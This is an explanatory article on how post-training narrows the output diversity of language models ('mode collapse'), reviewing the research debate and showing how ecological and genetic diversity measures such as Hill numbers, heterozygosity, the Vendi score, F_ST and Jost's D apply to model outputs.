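# Measuring how much behavioural diversity language models lose in post-training

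## What base and post-trained models are, and what it means for behaviour to narrow

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained in two stages. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict text across a very large collection of writing, which produces a base model. In post-training, they train it further on example answers, human preferences or rewards, which produces a post-trained model that answers questions and follows instructions.

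A post-trained model usually gives less varied outputs than the base model it came from. When a base model completes the same sentence about time 100 times, the endings tend to vary widely, but an assistant asked 100 times for a metaphor about time may mostly compare it to a river. Researchers call this narrowing "mode collapse" or "diversity collapse". It affects how far people can trust a model's confidence, how much of the model's knowledge appears in its answers, and what alignment researchers can learn from base models.

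### A probability distribution over texts

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer z to a prompt x is the product of these steps:

p(z | x) = p(z₁ | x) × p(z₂ | x, z₁) × p(z₃ | x, z₁, z₂) × …

A language model is a function from a prompt to a probability distribution over strings, as Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues define it in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). Sampling an answer means drawing one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again, repeating until the answer ends. Diversity is a property of the distribution, but researchers mostly see only samples from it.

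Temperature is a sampler setting. At temperature T, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1, these become about 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the chance of picking the most probable token approaches one. Many experiments also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 0.9.

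These sampling settings affect measured diversity, so a fair comparison holds them fixed, but they differ between studies. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) samples every model at temperature 0.6, although the recommended setting for its base model is 1.0. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) uses 1.0, so the two papers' diversity scores are not directly comparable.

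### From base model to assistant

Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to the token that came next. If a phrase continues in ten different ways across the training text, the model minimises its penalty by giving each continuation a probability that matches its frequency. Base models produce varied text mainly because the writing they learned from is varied and the objective rewards matching all of it. The same objective makes them awkward to use. OpenAI's *davinci-002* page describes its base models as able to generate language or code but "not trained with instruction following". Fortier and colleagues had to begin the sentence themselves to get a metaphor out of a base model ("Here is a metaphor about hope: hope is") and let the model complete it.

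Post-training commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts, each with an example answer, and train the model to make that answer more probable. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that a model that fit this data perfectly would put all its probability on the example answer for each training prompt. Real models don't reach that point, but the training objective doesn't reward keeping other answers probable.

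Next, developers train the model on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained the reward model for their summary experiments on about 64,000 comparisons. They subtracted a penalty from its score to discourage the language model from drifting away from the SFT model. The penalty was 0.05 times the KL divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same sort of ranked pairs but fits the language model to them without a reward model.

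Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human judgment with a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests.

Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers release a saved copy after each stage, illustrates how much data each stage uses. The developers pretrained the base model on about 6 trillion tokens of text. To make the version that reasons before it answers, they then used roughly 2.3 million SFT examples, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 reinforcement-learning prompts. They made other Olmo 3 versions by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO, so "post-trained" can refer to quite different training procedures.

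### Kinds of output

Behavioural diversity is variety across kinds of output, where a kind is a class of outputs that count as the same behaviour. Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of a model that may answer a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". All three strings belong to one kind, so counting distinct strings would make almost any model look diverse.

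Nakkiran and colleagues make this exact with a collapsing function B, which assigns every output to a class. The probability of a kind k is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings in it:

P(k | x) = Σ p(z | x), over all strings z with B(z) = k

Suppose a model gives the three Paris strings probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.20, and gives "Lyon" the remaining 0.05. Two randomly sampled answers will be different strings about 68% of the time, but they will name different cities less than 10% of the time.

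Measuring diversity requires choosing B, the rule that sorts outputs into kinds. The choice is easy for trivia questions, and Nakkiran and colleagues had a second language model reduce each output to a short answer. Fortier and colleagues sorted metaphors by their vehicle, the thing the writer compares the topic to, so all "time is a river" sentences count as one kind however they continue. Two programs might count as one kind if they compute the same thing. Short stories have no obvious rule, since the kinds could be plots, themes or endings. Merging two kinds can only lower the chance that two draws differ, and splitting a kind can only raise it, so a claim that a model has narrowed is incomplete without the sorting rule.

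### Wording, meaning and stance

Measured diversity can rise or fall depending on whether outputs are sorted by wording or by meaning. Karouzos and colleagues found that, on a story-writing task, post-training made the wording more varied but the meanings more similar.

Readers notice similarity in both content and form. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had annotators rate 90 pairs of responses for overall similarity, and then separately for similarity of meaning and of form. Meaning correlated more strongly with the overall rating (0.71 with form held constant), but form also correlated with it (0.33 with meaning held constant). A model could vary its content a good deal and still seem repetitive because it formats every answer as the same bulleted list.

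Stance is the position an answer takes on a question where people reasonably disagree. Ten answers can vary in meaning but not in stance if they give ten different arguments for the same side. Answers can also differ in stance while sharing a topic and nearly all their words, as "the law should pass" and "the law should not pass" do. Dierking and colleagues study stance with everyday scenarios that offer two reasonable actions, one for each end of a cultural scale such as individualism against collectivism.

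They also distinguish two kinds of loss. Default collapse means that a model's answers to a neutral prompt concentrate on one perspective. Steerability loss means that the model no longer reliably adopts another perspective when a user explicitly asks for it. An assistant that suggests recipes with meat by default, but switches when it learns that the user is vegan, shows default collapse without steerability loss.

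### Within one prompt and across many

Within-prompt diversity is the variety among many answers to the same prompt, and pooled diversity is the variety among answers to many different prompts. Kirk and colleagues measured both using 500 prompts with 16 answers each. They calculated within-prompt diversity by scoring each prompt's 16 answers as a set and averaging the 500 scores. They calculated pooled diversity by taking one answer to each prompt and scoring those 500 answers as a single set.

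A model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt, but a different answer to each prompt, has no within-prompt diversity but plenty of pooled diversity. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF substantially reduced within-prompt diversity compared with SFT. It reduced pooled diversity less, and only on some measures.

Similarity between models is separate from narrowing within a single model, so evidence of one is not evidence of the other. Comparing releases from 2024 to 2026, Qiu and colleagues found that individual models had become more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, but the distances between models grew on 14 of 21.

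### How the question arose

Researchers had reported less varied output after reinforcement learning since at least 2021. The argument over its cause took shape with *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post published on 8 November 2022 by janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture. It compared davinci, a base model in OpenAI's GPT-3 series, with text-davinci-002, a post-trained one. Given the question "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 nearly always produced a reply that there was no one answer, often with more than 99% probability on a single token. When prompted for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42, while text-davinci-002 leaned heavily towards 97.

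Raising the temperature did not undo this. At 1.4 the answers barely changed, and at 1.9 they turned into nonsense without becoming usefully varied. When janus rewrote a sentence in the middle of an answer, the model often returned to its original ending, sometimes word for word. janus also relayed an anecdote from Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, about a model trained too hard towards positive sentiment, which ended every story at a wedding party. That model lost pooled diversity, because its stories converged across prompts. The loss in text-davinci-002 was mainly within prompts, since its fixed answers still differed from one prompt to the next.

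In the post's first title, janus attributed the mode collapse to RLHF, but then learned that text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF and said so in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company had used supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers rated 7 out of 7. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said that those outputs came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of these were RLHF models, fine-tuning on their outputs could still have copied their narrowness.

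In 2023 a follow-up from Conjecture ran the same test on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and did not find the pull towards 97. Across four prompts, it also found no consistent tendency for the base model to have the highest entropy, meaning the widest spread of probability over the next token. The initial comparison used davinci as the base model, but commenters pointed out that the later models were not built on it. Using the correct base model, code-davinci-002, changed the results little, although the base model no longer had strikingly low entropy on any prompt.

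Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, was not persuaded. In a comment, Gwern ranked davinci as the most varied of the three models and text-davinci-003 as the least, and complained that text-davinci-003 would hardly write a poem that didn't rhyme. Gwern's main objection was that next-token entropy measures only a single step. A strong chess player may have many equally good moves at every turn and still always win, and a model may have many possible next words on every line of a story and still always end it with a wedding. Gwern proposed comparing whole outputs by their embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. The follow-up's author had already tried this and given up, because the embeddings put similar completions far apart.

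Gwern was right on the general point. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* later separated the diversity of token predictions from the diversity of finished outputs, and reported that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently. The episode itself could not show what caused the narrowing, because it relied on a few prompts and on models whose training data OpenAI had not published.

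### Error removal or real loss

Post-training is meant to narrow behaviour in some ways. If a base model gets a sum right half the time and spreads its other answers over forty wrong numbers, a model that always gets it right is less diverse but better. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) makes this point about mathematics, and tests the hypothesis that aligned models' answers lose only low-quality information. It also considers whether some variety has moved into individual answers, since aligned models tend to write longer ones, and one long answer can hold several views that a base model would have spread over several samples. A reply beneath janus's post made a similar argument that if a model's probability for "yes" is 80%, a useful assistant should answer "probably" every time rather than "yes" four times in five.

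That defence does not apply to the random integers, because 97 is no more correct than 12. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2023 survey, treats mode collapse as beneficial in some cases and harmful in others. To find out which case applies, researchers can exclude the bad outputs and measure the diversity of the rest. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* defines "effective semantic diversity" as diversity among outputs that meet a quality threshold. Karouzos and colleagues measure diversity once over all outputs and once over only the correct ones, and find that the share of the loss due to error removal varies considerably between tasks. Their method requires answers that a program can mark right or wrong. A program cannot do this for stories and opinions, where people have most reason to want variety,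 so the result there depends on who or what judges quality.

### Creation or exposure

The other dispute is about where the narrowness comes from. Fortier and colleagues argue that it is already in the base model after pretraining, and that post-training reveals and amplifies it. A base model's answers to a bare prompt vary partly because the model is uncertain what sort of document it is completing, and context can remove that uncertainty without any training. When Fortier and colleagues put a cheerful assistant's opening words before the request for a metaphor, the base models' answers clustered around a few stock metaphors, much as an assistant's do.

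Other findings suggest that post-training does more than this. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that diversity rises with model size in base models but falls with it in post-trained models, and that more SFT examples reduce semantic diversity further. Neither result is easy to explain if the narrowness was already in the base model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the objective itself, because maximising expected reward tends to concentrate a model on few outcomes even when several are equally good.

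The two accounts overlap, because a training method that sharpens a distribution will often favour the answers that were already most likely. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives such a sharpening for RLHF and DPO. The accounts differ most clearly over answers that were rare in the base model. If the exposure account is right, the kind of answer that dominates after post-training should already be common in the base model under some ordinary prompt. janus saw no sign of this in the random integers, where text-davinci-002's ranking of the numbers looked mostly unrelated to davinci's.

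To test whether fine-tuning can create a narrow habit, Fortier and colleagues added implausible food metaphors to the SFT data. A single example of "time is a sandwich" had no visible effect on the model's answers, but five to seven repeats were enough to teach it. Fine-tuning can evidently create such a habit, but it is still unclear how often ordinary post-training data do so.

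## Diversity measures from ecology and genetics

Once a researcher has sorted a model's outputs into kinds, the answers to a prompt become a list of frequencies. For example, 30% of the metaphors for time might compare it to a river and 20% to a thief. Ecologists get the same sort of list when they count the birds of each species in a wood, as do geneticists when they count alleles, the variants of a gene, in a population. Both fields have argued for decades about how to turn such a list into a single number. Much of that argument applies to language models, because the mathematics does not depend on what the frequencies describe.

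### Effective numbers

Counting kinds can overstate diversity when one kind is far more common than the rest. There are eight species of great ape, but 99.99% of all great apes are human, so the mathematician Tom Leinster suggests in *Entropy and diversity* (2020) that for global ecology there is effectively only one. Ecologists quantify this with the effective number of species, the number of equally common species that would be as diverse as the actual community.

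An article of the same name by the ecologist Lou Jost gives a general recipe for finding it. As Jost, in *Entropy and diversity* (2006), explains, one first picks an index of diversity, then asks how many equally common kinds would give the same value of that index. Many indices depend on the sum of the frequencies after raising each to some power q. For D equally common kinds, each with frequency 1/D, that sum is D × (1/D)^q, or D^(1−q). Setting this equal to the sum for the real list and solving for D gives the Hill number of order q:

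D_q = (p₁^q + p₂^q + p₃^q + …)^(1/(1−q))

Hill numbers are named after the ecologist Mark Hill. *Diversity and evenness* (Hill, 1973) showed that three measures already in common use (the number of species, Shannon's entropy and Simpson's index) belong to one continuous family. All members of the family estimate the effective number of species and differ only in how far they include or ignore rarer species.

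Four orders matter most:

- At q = 0 every frequency that isn't zero becomes 1, so D₀ is the number of kinds, which ecologists call richness.
- At q = 1 the formula divides by zero, but as q approaches 1 its value approaches exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), the exponential of Shannon entropy.
- At q = 2 it is 1/Σ pᵢ², the inverse of Simpson's index.
- As q grows without limit it approaches 1/max pᵢ, which depends only on the most common kind.

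The Hill number can also be understood as an average. Each output belongs to a kind, and each kind makes up some share of all outputs. The Hill number is one divided by the average of this share over randomly drawn outputs, so diversity is high when a typical output belongs to a rare kind. The order q sets the type of average: the harmonic mean at q = 0, the geometric mean at q = 1, the ordinary mean at q = 2 and the maximum at infinity.

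Jost proves that Hill numbers of every order also have a doubling property. If each kind splits into two equally common halves, the Hill number doubles. Suppose that, for both the base model and the post-trained model, half the answers of each kind have bullets. If a researcher starts to count bulleted and unbulleted answers as separate kinds, both models' scores double and the ratio between them stays the same. The ratio is therefore safer to report than either score alone, though it still depends on the sorting rule. If post-training has made the model use bullets every time, the finer rule doubles only the base model's score.

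### A worked example

Suppose a base model's answers to some prompt fall into eight kinds, with frequencies 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. After post-training only three kinds remain, at 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. For the base model at order 2, the squares of the frequencies add up to 0.18, and 1/0.18 is about 5.6. The other orders work in the same way:

| Order | Base model | Post-trained model | Share remaining |
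|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 (number of kinds) | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| q = 1 (exponential of Shannon entropy) | 6.5 | 1.5 | 23% |
| q = 2 (inverse Simpson) | 5.6 | 1.2 | 22% |
| q = ∞ (1/max p) | 3.3 | 1.1 | 33% |

The model has lost between 62% and 78% of its diversity, depending on the order q, and no single figure is the correct one. Low orders are more relevant to someone who wants an occasional unusual idea from a model, and high orders to someone who will read only two or three answers. Jost singles out q = 1 because it weighs each kind exactly in proportion to its frequency, while lower orders favour rare kinds and higher orders favour common ones.

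If the base model's eight kinds of answer were equally common, its score would be 8 at every order. The drop from 8 to 3.3 down its column reflects how uneven its answers were before any post-training.

Ecologists can calculate diversity at every order q instead of choosing one. The graph of D_q against q is called a diversity profile, and it never rises as q increases. In *Measuring diversity* (2012), Leinster and Cobbold recommend comparing communities by their profiles rather than by any single statistic. If one model's profile lies above another's at every q, as the base model's does here, the first model is more diverse no matter how much weight rare kinds are given.

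Profiles can also cross. Leinster describes two bird communities, one with four species but dominated by one of them, and another with three equally common species. The first is more diverse at low orders, and the second is more diverse at high ones. The same could happen with two assistants if one nearly always gives a stock answer but occasionally gives one of many unusual ones, and the other gives three answers equally often. Calling one of them "more diverse" then has no definite meaning unless the order is specified.

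### Expected heterozygosity

Geneticists more often use expected heterozygosity, the probability that two random draws are of different kinds. Two draws are both of kind i with probability pᵢ², so

H = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Ecologists call the same quantity the Gini–Simpson index. The 68% chance that two sampled answers about the capital of France are different strings is an expected heterozygosity if each string counts as its own kind. In the worked example, H is 0.82 for the base model and 0.18 for the post-trained one.

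Heterozygosity (H) and the Hill number of order 2 (D₂) use the same sum of squares, with D₂ = 1/(1 − H), so they always rank two models the same way. Their ratios and percentage changes differ, however, which is the basis of Jost's main objection to the raw indices. A community that goes from 20 equally common species to 10 has lost half its diversity in the ordinary sense, and D₂ halves, but heterozygosity falls only from 0.95 to 0.90. Going from two equally common species to one also halves D₂, but heterozygosity falls from 0.5 to 0.

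Shannon entropy has a milder version of the same problem. Jost imagines ecologists who measure an entropy of 4.5 before a treatment and 4.1 after, call the difference small, and resort to a significance test. The effective number of species in the community fell from 90 to 60.

How much this distortion matters for language models depends on how varied the outputs are. In the worked example, heterozygosity falls by 77% and the effective number of order 2 by 78%, so it makes almost no difference which one a researcher reports. The distortion is large when the post-trained model still gives many kinds of answer, as it might on an open-ended writing task. A drop in heterozygosity from 0.95 to 0.90 on such a task looks much smaller than a drop from 0.5 to 0 on a short question, though both halve the effective number. Heterozygosity is still convenient because it is an easily understood probability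 that a researcher can estimate by comparing pairs of outputs. Jost advises converting it to an effective number before comparing sizes.

### Kinds that resemble each other

Hill numbers treat any two different kinds as having nothing in common. Leinster and Cobbold remark that non-specialists are amazed to learn that six dramatically different species score no higher than six species of barnacle. The same problem arises with language model outputs. Sorting by noun would put "Time is a river" and "time is a stream" in different kinds, even though a model that alternates between them is not versatile.

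Leinster and Cobbold add a similarity Zᵢⱼ for each pair of kinds, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. They then replace the frequency of a kind with its ordinariness, the average similarity between that kind and a randomly drawn individual:

(Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

The diversity of order q is one divided by the average ordinariness, with the same choice of averages as before:

D_q^Z = (Σᵢ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

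When all similarities between different kinds are zero, ordinariness is just frequency and the formula reduces to the Hill number.

In a sample where the metaphors river, stream and thief are equally common, river and stream might have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0 to thief. River and stream would then each have an ordinariness of (1 + 0.8)/3 = 0.6, and thief would have 1/3. The average is about 0.51, so the diversity of order 2 is about 1.96. It would be 3 if the three metaphors were unrelated, and 1.8 if the researcher merged river and stream into one kind. A similarity between 0 and 1 gives a diversity between 1.8 and 3, so the researcher doesn't have to treat river and stream as either identical or unrelated.

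The method doesn't require sorting individuals into kinds. Leinster and Cobbold apply it to microbes, for which biologists have good measures of genetic similarity but no agreed definition of a species. Diversity of order 2 can be estimated by drawing pairs of microbes at random, averaging their similarities and taking the reciprocal. Much the same is true of short stories, whose similarity can be measured even though there is no agreed way to sort them into kinds.

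The researcher still has a choice to make, but it is now about what counts as similar and on what scale. When the raw data are distances d running from zero upwards, Leinster and Cobbold suggest converting them to similarities with Z = e^(−ud), where the constant u sets the scale. With a very large u, every distinct output counts as a separate kind, and with a very small one they all merge. A score of 12 effective outputs therefore means little without the similarity function and its scale.

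### Rao's quadratic entropy

An older measure works with dissimilarities directly. Rao's quadratic entropy is the expected dissimilarity between two random draws:

Q = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

If dᵢⱼ is 1 for every pair of different kinds, Q is the expected heterozygosity. If dᵢⱼ is the number of positions at which two DNA sequences differ, Q is nucleotide diversity, which *Disagreement in FST estimators* defines as the mean number of nucleotide differences between two randomly selected sequences from a population.

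Mean pairwise distance, perhaps the simplest way to score the diversity of a set of texts, also has this form. The researcher turns n sampled outputs into embeddings and averages the distance over all pairs, so each output counts as a kind with frequency 1/n. Many researchers leave out the comparison of each output with itself, which only multiplies the result by n/(n − 1). The mean embedding distance between answers, used to measure diversity lost in post-training, is therefore the same kind of measure as nucleotide diversity in genetics.

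Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, show on toy data that average dissimilarity, Q, flattens out as variety increases. With two, four and eight equally common and wholly dissimilar kinds, Q is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Jost's objection therefore applies here too, and the remedy is similar. If similarity is one minus dissimilarity, then 1/(1 − Q) is Leinster and Cobbold's diversity of order 2. This conversion requires that a dissimilarity of 1 means having nothing in common. Leinster and Cobbold warn that dissimilarities above 1 destroy the connection with heterozygosity, and the cosine distance between two embeddings can reach 2.

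Mean distance also combines the number of types of answer with how different those types are. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019) separates diversity into three components: variety (the number of types), balance (how evenly the frequencies are spread over them) and disparity (how different the types are). Suppose a base model gives 20 equally common types of answer, each about 0.42 from every other, and its post-trained version gives two equally common types, 0.8 apart. The mean distance is 0.4 in both cases, although variety has fallen by nine-tenths and disparity has risen.

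### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng designed the Vendi score partly to deal with such cases. It takes a sample of n outputs and a similarity function that gives 1 for identical outputs. The calculation has four steps:

1. Fill an n × n matrix K with the similarities between all pairs of outputs.
2. Divide every entry by n.
3. Find the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of the result. They add up to one, and for a suitable similarity function, such as the cosine between embeddings, none is negative.
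4. Treat them as if they were frequencies and calculate exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

The eigenvalues measure how much of the sample lies along each of a set of independent directions. If ten outputs consist of nine copies of one answer and a single unrelated answer, the matrix has two nonzero eigenvalues, 0.9 and 0.1, which are the frequencies of the two answers. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024) prove in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* that the eigenvalues equal the frequencies of the kinds whenever different kinds are wholly dissimilar. The Vendi score is then the Hill number of order 1. When kinds partly resemble each other, more of the sample lies along the directions they share, and the score falls.

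The Vendi score is about 6.4 for the 20 kinds in the previous example and about 2.0 for the two kinds, so it detects a loss of diversity that mean distance misses.

The Vendi score can also distinguish samples that differ only in how their features combine. For example, suppose stories have two features, a setting (sea or city) and an ending (wedding or funeral), and two stories have a similarity of 0.5 for each feature they share. The first sample contains two sea stories that end in weddings and two city stories that end in funerals. The second contains one story of each of the four combinations. Average dissimilarity is 0.5 in both samples, and Leinster and Cobbold's measure is 2 in both at every order. The Vendi score is 2 for the first sample and 2.8 for the second.

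The Vendi score has its own limits because it uses only the similarities between pairs. Van Dam describes three industries that each employ three occupations. If all three industries share one occupation, there are seven occupations in total. If each pair of industries shares a different occupation, there are six. Every pair has a similarity of 1/5 in both cases, so any measure calculated from pairwise similarities, including the Vendi score, gives them the same value. The same would be true of three essays that all share one argument and three essays in which each pair shares a different argument. Van Dam avoids the problem by working from the features themselves, which is practical for occupations in census data but harder for the contents of an essay.

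Pasarkar and Dieng extend the Vendi score to every order by putting the eigenvalues into Hill's formula. On toy data with four very unequal classes, the original score, which has order 1, was about 3, and orders below 1 came closer to four. For images, they recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 to measure diversity and infinite order to detect duplicates. Low orders need some care with text, because the score at order 0 is the number of eigenvalues above zero, and a slight change of wording can count as much as a new idea. A researcher who uses a low order to check whether rare kinds of output have survived may instead measure whether the model still rewords the same ideas.

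### Comparing prompts and models

All these measures describe one set of outputs. To compare sets, geneticists divide a population into groups, and for language models a group can be the answers to one prompt or the answers from one model. Let H_S be the average heterozygosity within the groups and H_T the heterozygosity after pooling them with equal weight. The standard comparison is

F_ST = (H_T − H_S)/H_T

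The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced F_ST. Masatoshi Nei later gave it this form, under the name G_ST, so that it would work for genes with many alleles. When the groups are diverse, it is a poor measure of how different they are, though people often read it that way. Suppose two models are as different as possible, with no kinds of answer in common, and each produces ten equally common kinds. Then H_S is 0.90, H_T is 0.95, and F_ST is only about 0.05.

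The reason is that heterozygosity cannot exceed 1, so when H_S is high, H_T can be only slightly higher. *Differentiation measures for conservation genetics* (Jost, Archer and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example in which two populations with 20 alleles each have none in common, yet F_ST is only 0.03. A conservation manager who took this to mean that the populations were nearly the same might let one die out, and half the alleles would be lost.

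Jost's alternative is

D = [(H_T − H_S)/(1 − H_S)] × [d/(d − 1)]

where d is the number of groups. (This D, without a subscript, is separate from the Hill numbers D_q.) It is 0 when all groups have the same kinds at the same frequencies, and 1 when no two groups have a kind in common. For the two models with ten kinds each, it is (0.05/0.10) × 2 = 1.

F_ST can also err in the opposite direction. Jost and colleagues describe ten populations that each contain a single allele, the same one in nine of them. F_ST is 1, its maximum, even though nine of the populations are identical, while D is 0.2. They conclude that F_ST measures how close populations are to fixation, where each has only one allele left, and that it complements D.

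This matters for studies of narrowing, because narrowing pushes groups towards fixation. If post-training reduces each of the two models with ten kinds to one of its own kinds, the models still have no kinds in common, so D stays at 1. F_ST, however, rises from 0.05 to 1. Anyone who used F_ST to test whether post-training makes models differ more from each other would find a large effect that comes entirely from the loss of variety within each model.

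*Jost's D, and FST are similarly constrained by allele frequencies* (2019) disputes the claim that D avoids the limits on F_ST, and Alcala and Rosenberg (2022), in *Mathematical constraints on FST*, derive the range of F_ST from the frequency of the most common allele. D cannot reach 1 when there are fewer kinds than groups. If five models always answer a question with yes and five others always answer no, D is only 0.56. D also gives most weight to common kinds. Jost and colleagues construct two populations that contain the same 11 alleles, with one allele at 95% in one population and a different allele at 95% in the other. D is 0.99, although a measure that only counts shared alleles would show no difference.

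Ecologists make the same comparison by multiplication. They call the effective number within groups alpha diversity, the pooled effective number gamma diversity, and gamma divided by alpha beta diversity, which is the effective number of distinct groups. Three imaginary models, each answering ten prompts, illustrate how these quantities separate the kinds of narrowing that the early posts on mode collapse described:

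| Model | Within prompts (alpha) | Pooled (gamma) | Distinct prompts (beta) | F_ST | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five equally common answers to each prompt, none in common | 5 | 50 | 10 | 0.18 | 1 |
| One fixed answer to each prompt, all different | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| The same answer to every prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 | undefined | 0 |

The fixed answers of text-davinci-002 were close to the second row, and the model that ended every story at a wedding party was approaching the third.

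Averaging effective numbers over prompts can make the average prompt look more diverse than all the answers pooled together. If a model gives one answer to the first of two prompts and nine equally common answers to the second, with none in common, the average of the two effective numbers is 5, but the pooled effective number of order 2 is only 3.6. Jost instead averages the heterozygosities and then converts the result to an effective number. The average heterozygosity here is 0.44, which converts to 1.8, and dividing 3.6 by 1.8 gives 2, the correct number of distinct prompts. For heterozygosity, this method works only if the prompts have equal weight.

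The same problem occurs with real data. Jost reanalysed a survey of 11,696 butterflies from a South American rain forest, some caught in the canopy and some near the ground. A typical species was more than 30 times more common at one level than at the other. Dividing the average heterozygosity within levels by the pooled heterozygosity gives 0.95, which makes the two communities look nearly the same. Doing the same with effective numbers gives 0.59, close to the minimum of 0.5 for two communities with no species in common.

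### Deletion, reweighting and the genetic bottleneck

Post-training could reduce diversity by removing rare kinds of behaviour, or by keeping all the kinds and moving probability to the common ones. In population genetics, a bottleneck is a well-known case of the first without much of the second. A population shrinks to a few individuals and then grows again from the survivors. Rare alleles tend to disappear because none of the survivors happens to carry them, but heterozygosity falls much less.

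Ten survivors carry 20 copies of each gene, so an allele with frequency p is missing from all of them with probability (1 − p)^20. That is 82% for an allele at 0.01 and 1% for an allele at 0.20. Expected heterozygosity falls by only 1/20, or 5%. Suppose the population began with four alleles at 0.20 each and 20 alleles at 0.01 each. On average about 8 of the 24 alleles survive, but heterozygosity only falls from 0.84 to 0.80, so a geneticist who measured heterozygosity alone would miss the loss of two-thirds of the alleles.

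Calculating several orders makes the loss visible. In *A Tsallis-Entropy Lens on Genetic Variation*, Geleta, Mas Montserrat and Ioannidis (2025) do this for differences between populations, using a version of F_ST with an adjustable order. In genomes from the Pacific islands, French Polynesia resembles Samoa and Tonga at high orders but is distinct at order 1, where rarer variants count for more. Geleta and colleagues suggest French Polynesia may have been through more founder effects, the bottlenecks that occur when a few people settle a new island. More generally, they interpret a steep fall in F_ST between order 1 and order 2 as a sign of recent random change or repeated founding.

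For a language model, the relevant comparison is between the profiles of the base model and its post-trained version. The table below shows the effects of two artificial changes to the base model from the worked example. Deletion removes the five rarest kinds and rescales the frequencies of the other three. Reweighting keeps all eight kinds but squares their frequencies and rescales them, which favours the common ones.

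| Distribution | q = 0 | q = 1 | q = 2 | q = ∞ | Heterozygosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 0.82 |
| Base model after deletion only | 3 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.64 |
| Base model after reweighting only | 8 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.68 |
| Post-trained model | 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.18 |

Heterozygosity is 0.64 after deletion and 0.68 after reweighting, so it hardly distinguishes the two. The profiles are clearly different, starting low and staying nearly flat after deletion, but starting at the original 8 and falling steeply after reweighting. The post-trained model in the example must have undergone both changes. If its three kinds are the base model's three most common ones, deletion lowers diversity at order 2 from 5.6 to 2.8, and reweighting the remaining kinds lowers it further to 1.2.

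Finding out what training does to real models takes theory and experiment, and the low orders that separate the two processes are also the hardest to estimate from a small number of samples. "Deletion" is also a loose term, because a language model normally gives every possible token some probability, so a kind rarely disappears altogether. It becomes so improbable that nobody will ever see it, and top-p sampling can then reduce its probability to zero.

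A profile also doesn't show which kinds have survived. Leinster proves that the full profile determines the list of frequencies, but the list doesn't identify the kinds. The post-trained model's scores are the same whether the kind at 0.90 was the base model's most common kind or one that it produced 5% of the time. That difference is central to the dispute over whether post-training creates the narrowness or exposes it, and Jost's D can help detect it. If the post-trained model's three kinds are the base model's three most common, in the same order, D between the two models is 0.42. If they are the three that the base model produced only 5% of the time, D is 0.90. A high value would count against the view that post-training exposes the narrowness only if it persisted when the researcher gave the base model other ordinary prompts.

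### Where the biological analogy fails

Much of population genetics depends on alleles passing from parents to offspring. Under Wright's simplified island model, in which equal populations exchange migrants, F_ST at equilibrium depends mainly on the number of migrants per generation, provided that mutation is rare. Geleta and colleagues note that intermediate values of Jost's D have no such direct interpretation. This is a good reason for geneticists to keep F_ST, but it doesn't apply to language models, because a model's sampled answers don't descend from one another and no answers migrate between models. The formulas are still valid descriptions of frequencies, but we can't infer from an F_ST of 0.05 between two assistants how much training data they share.

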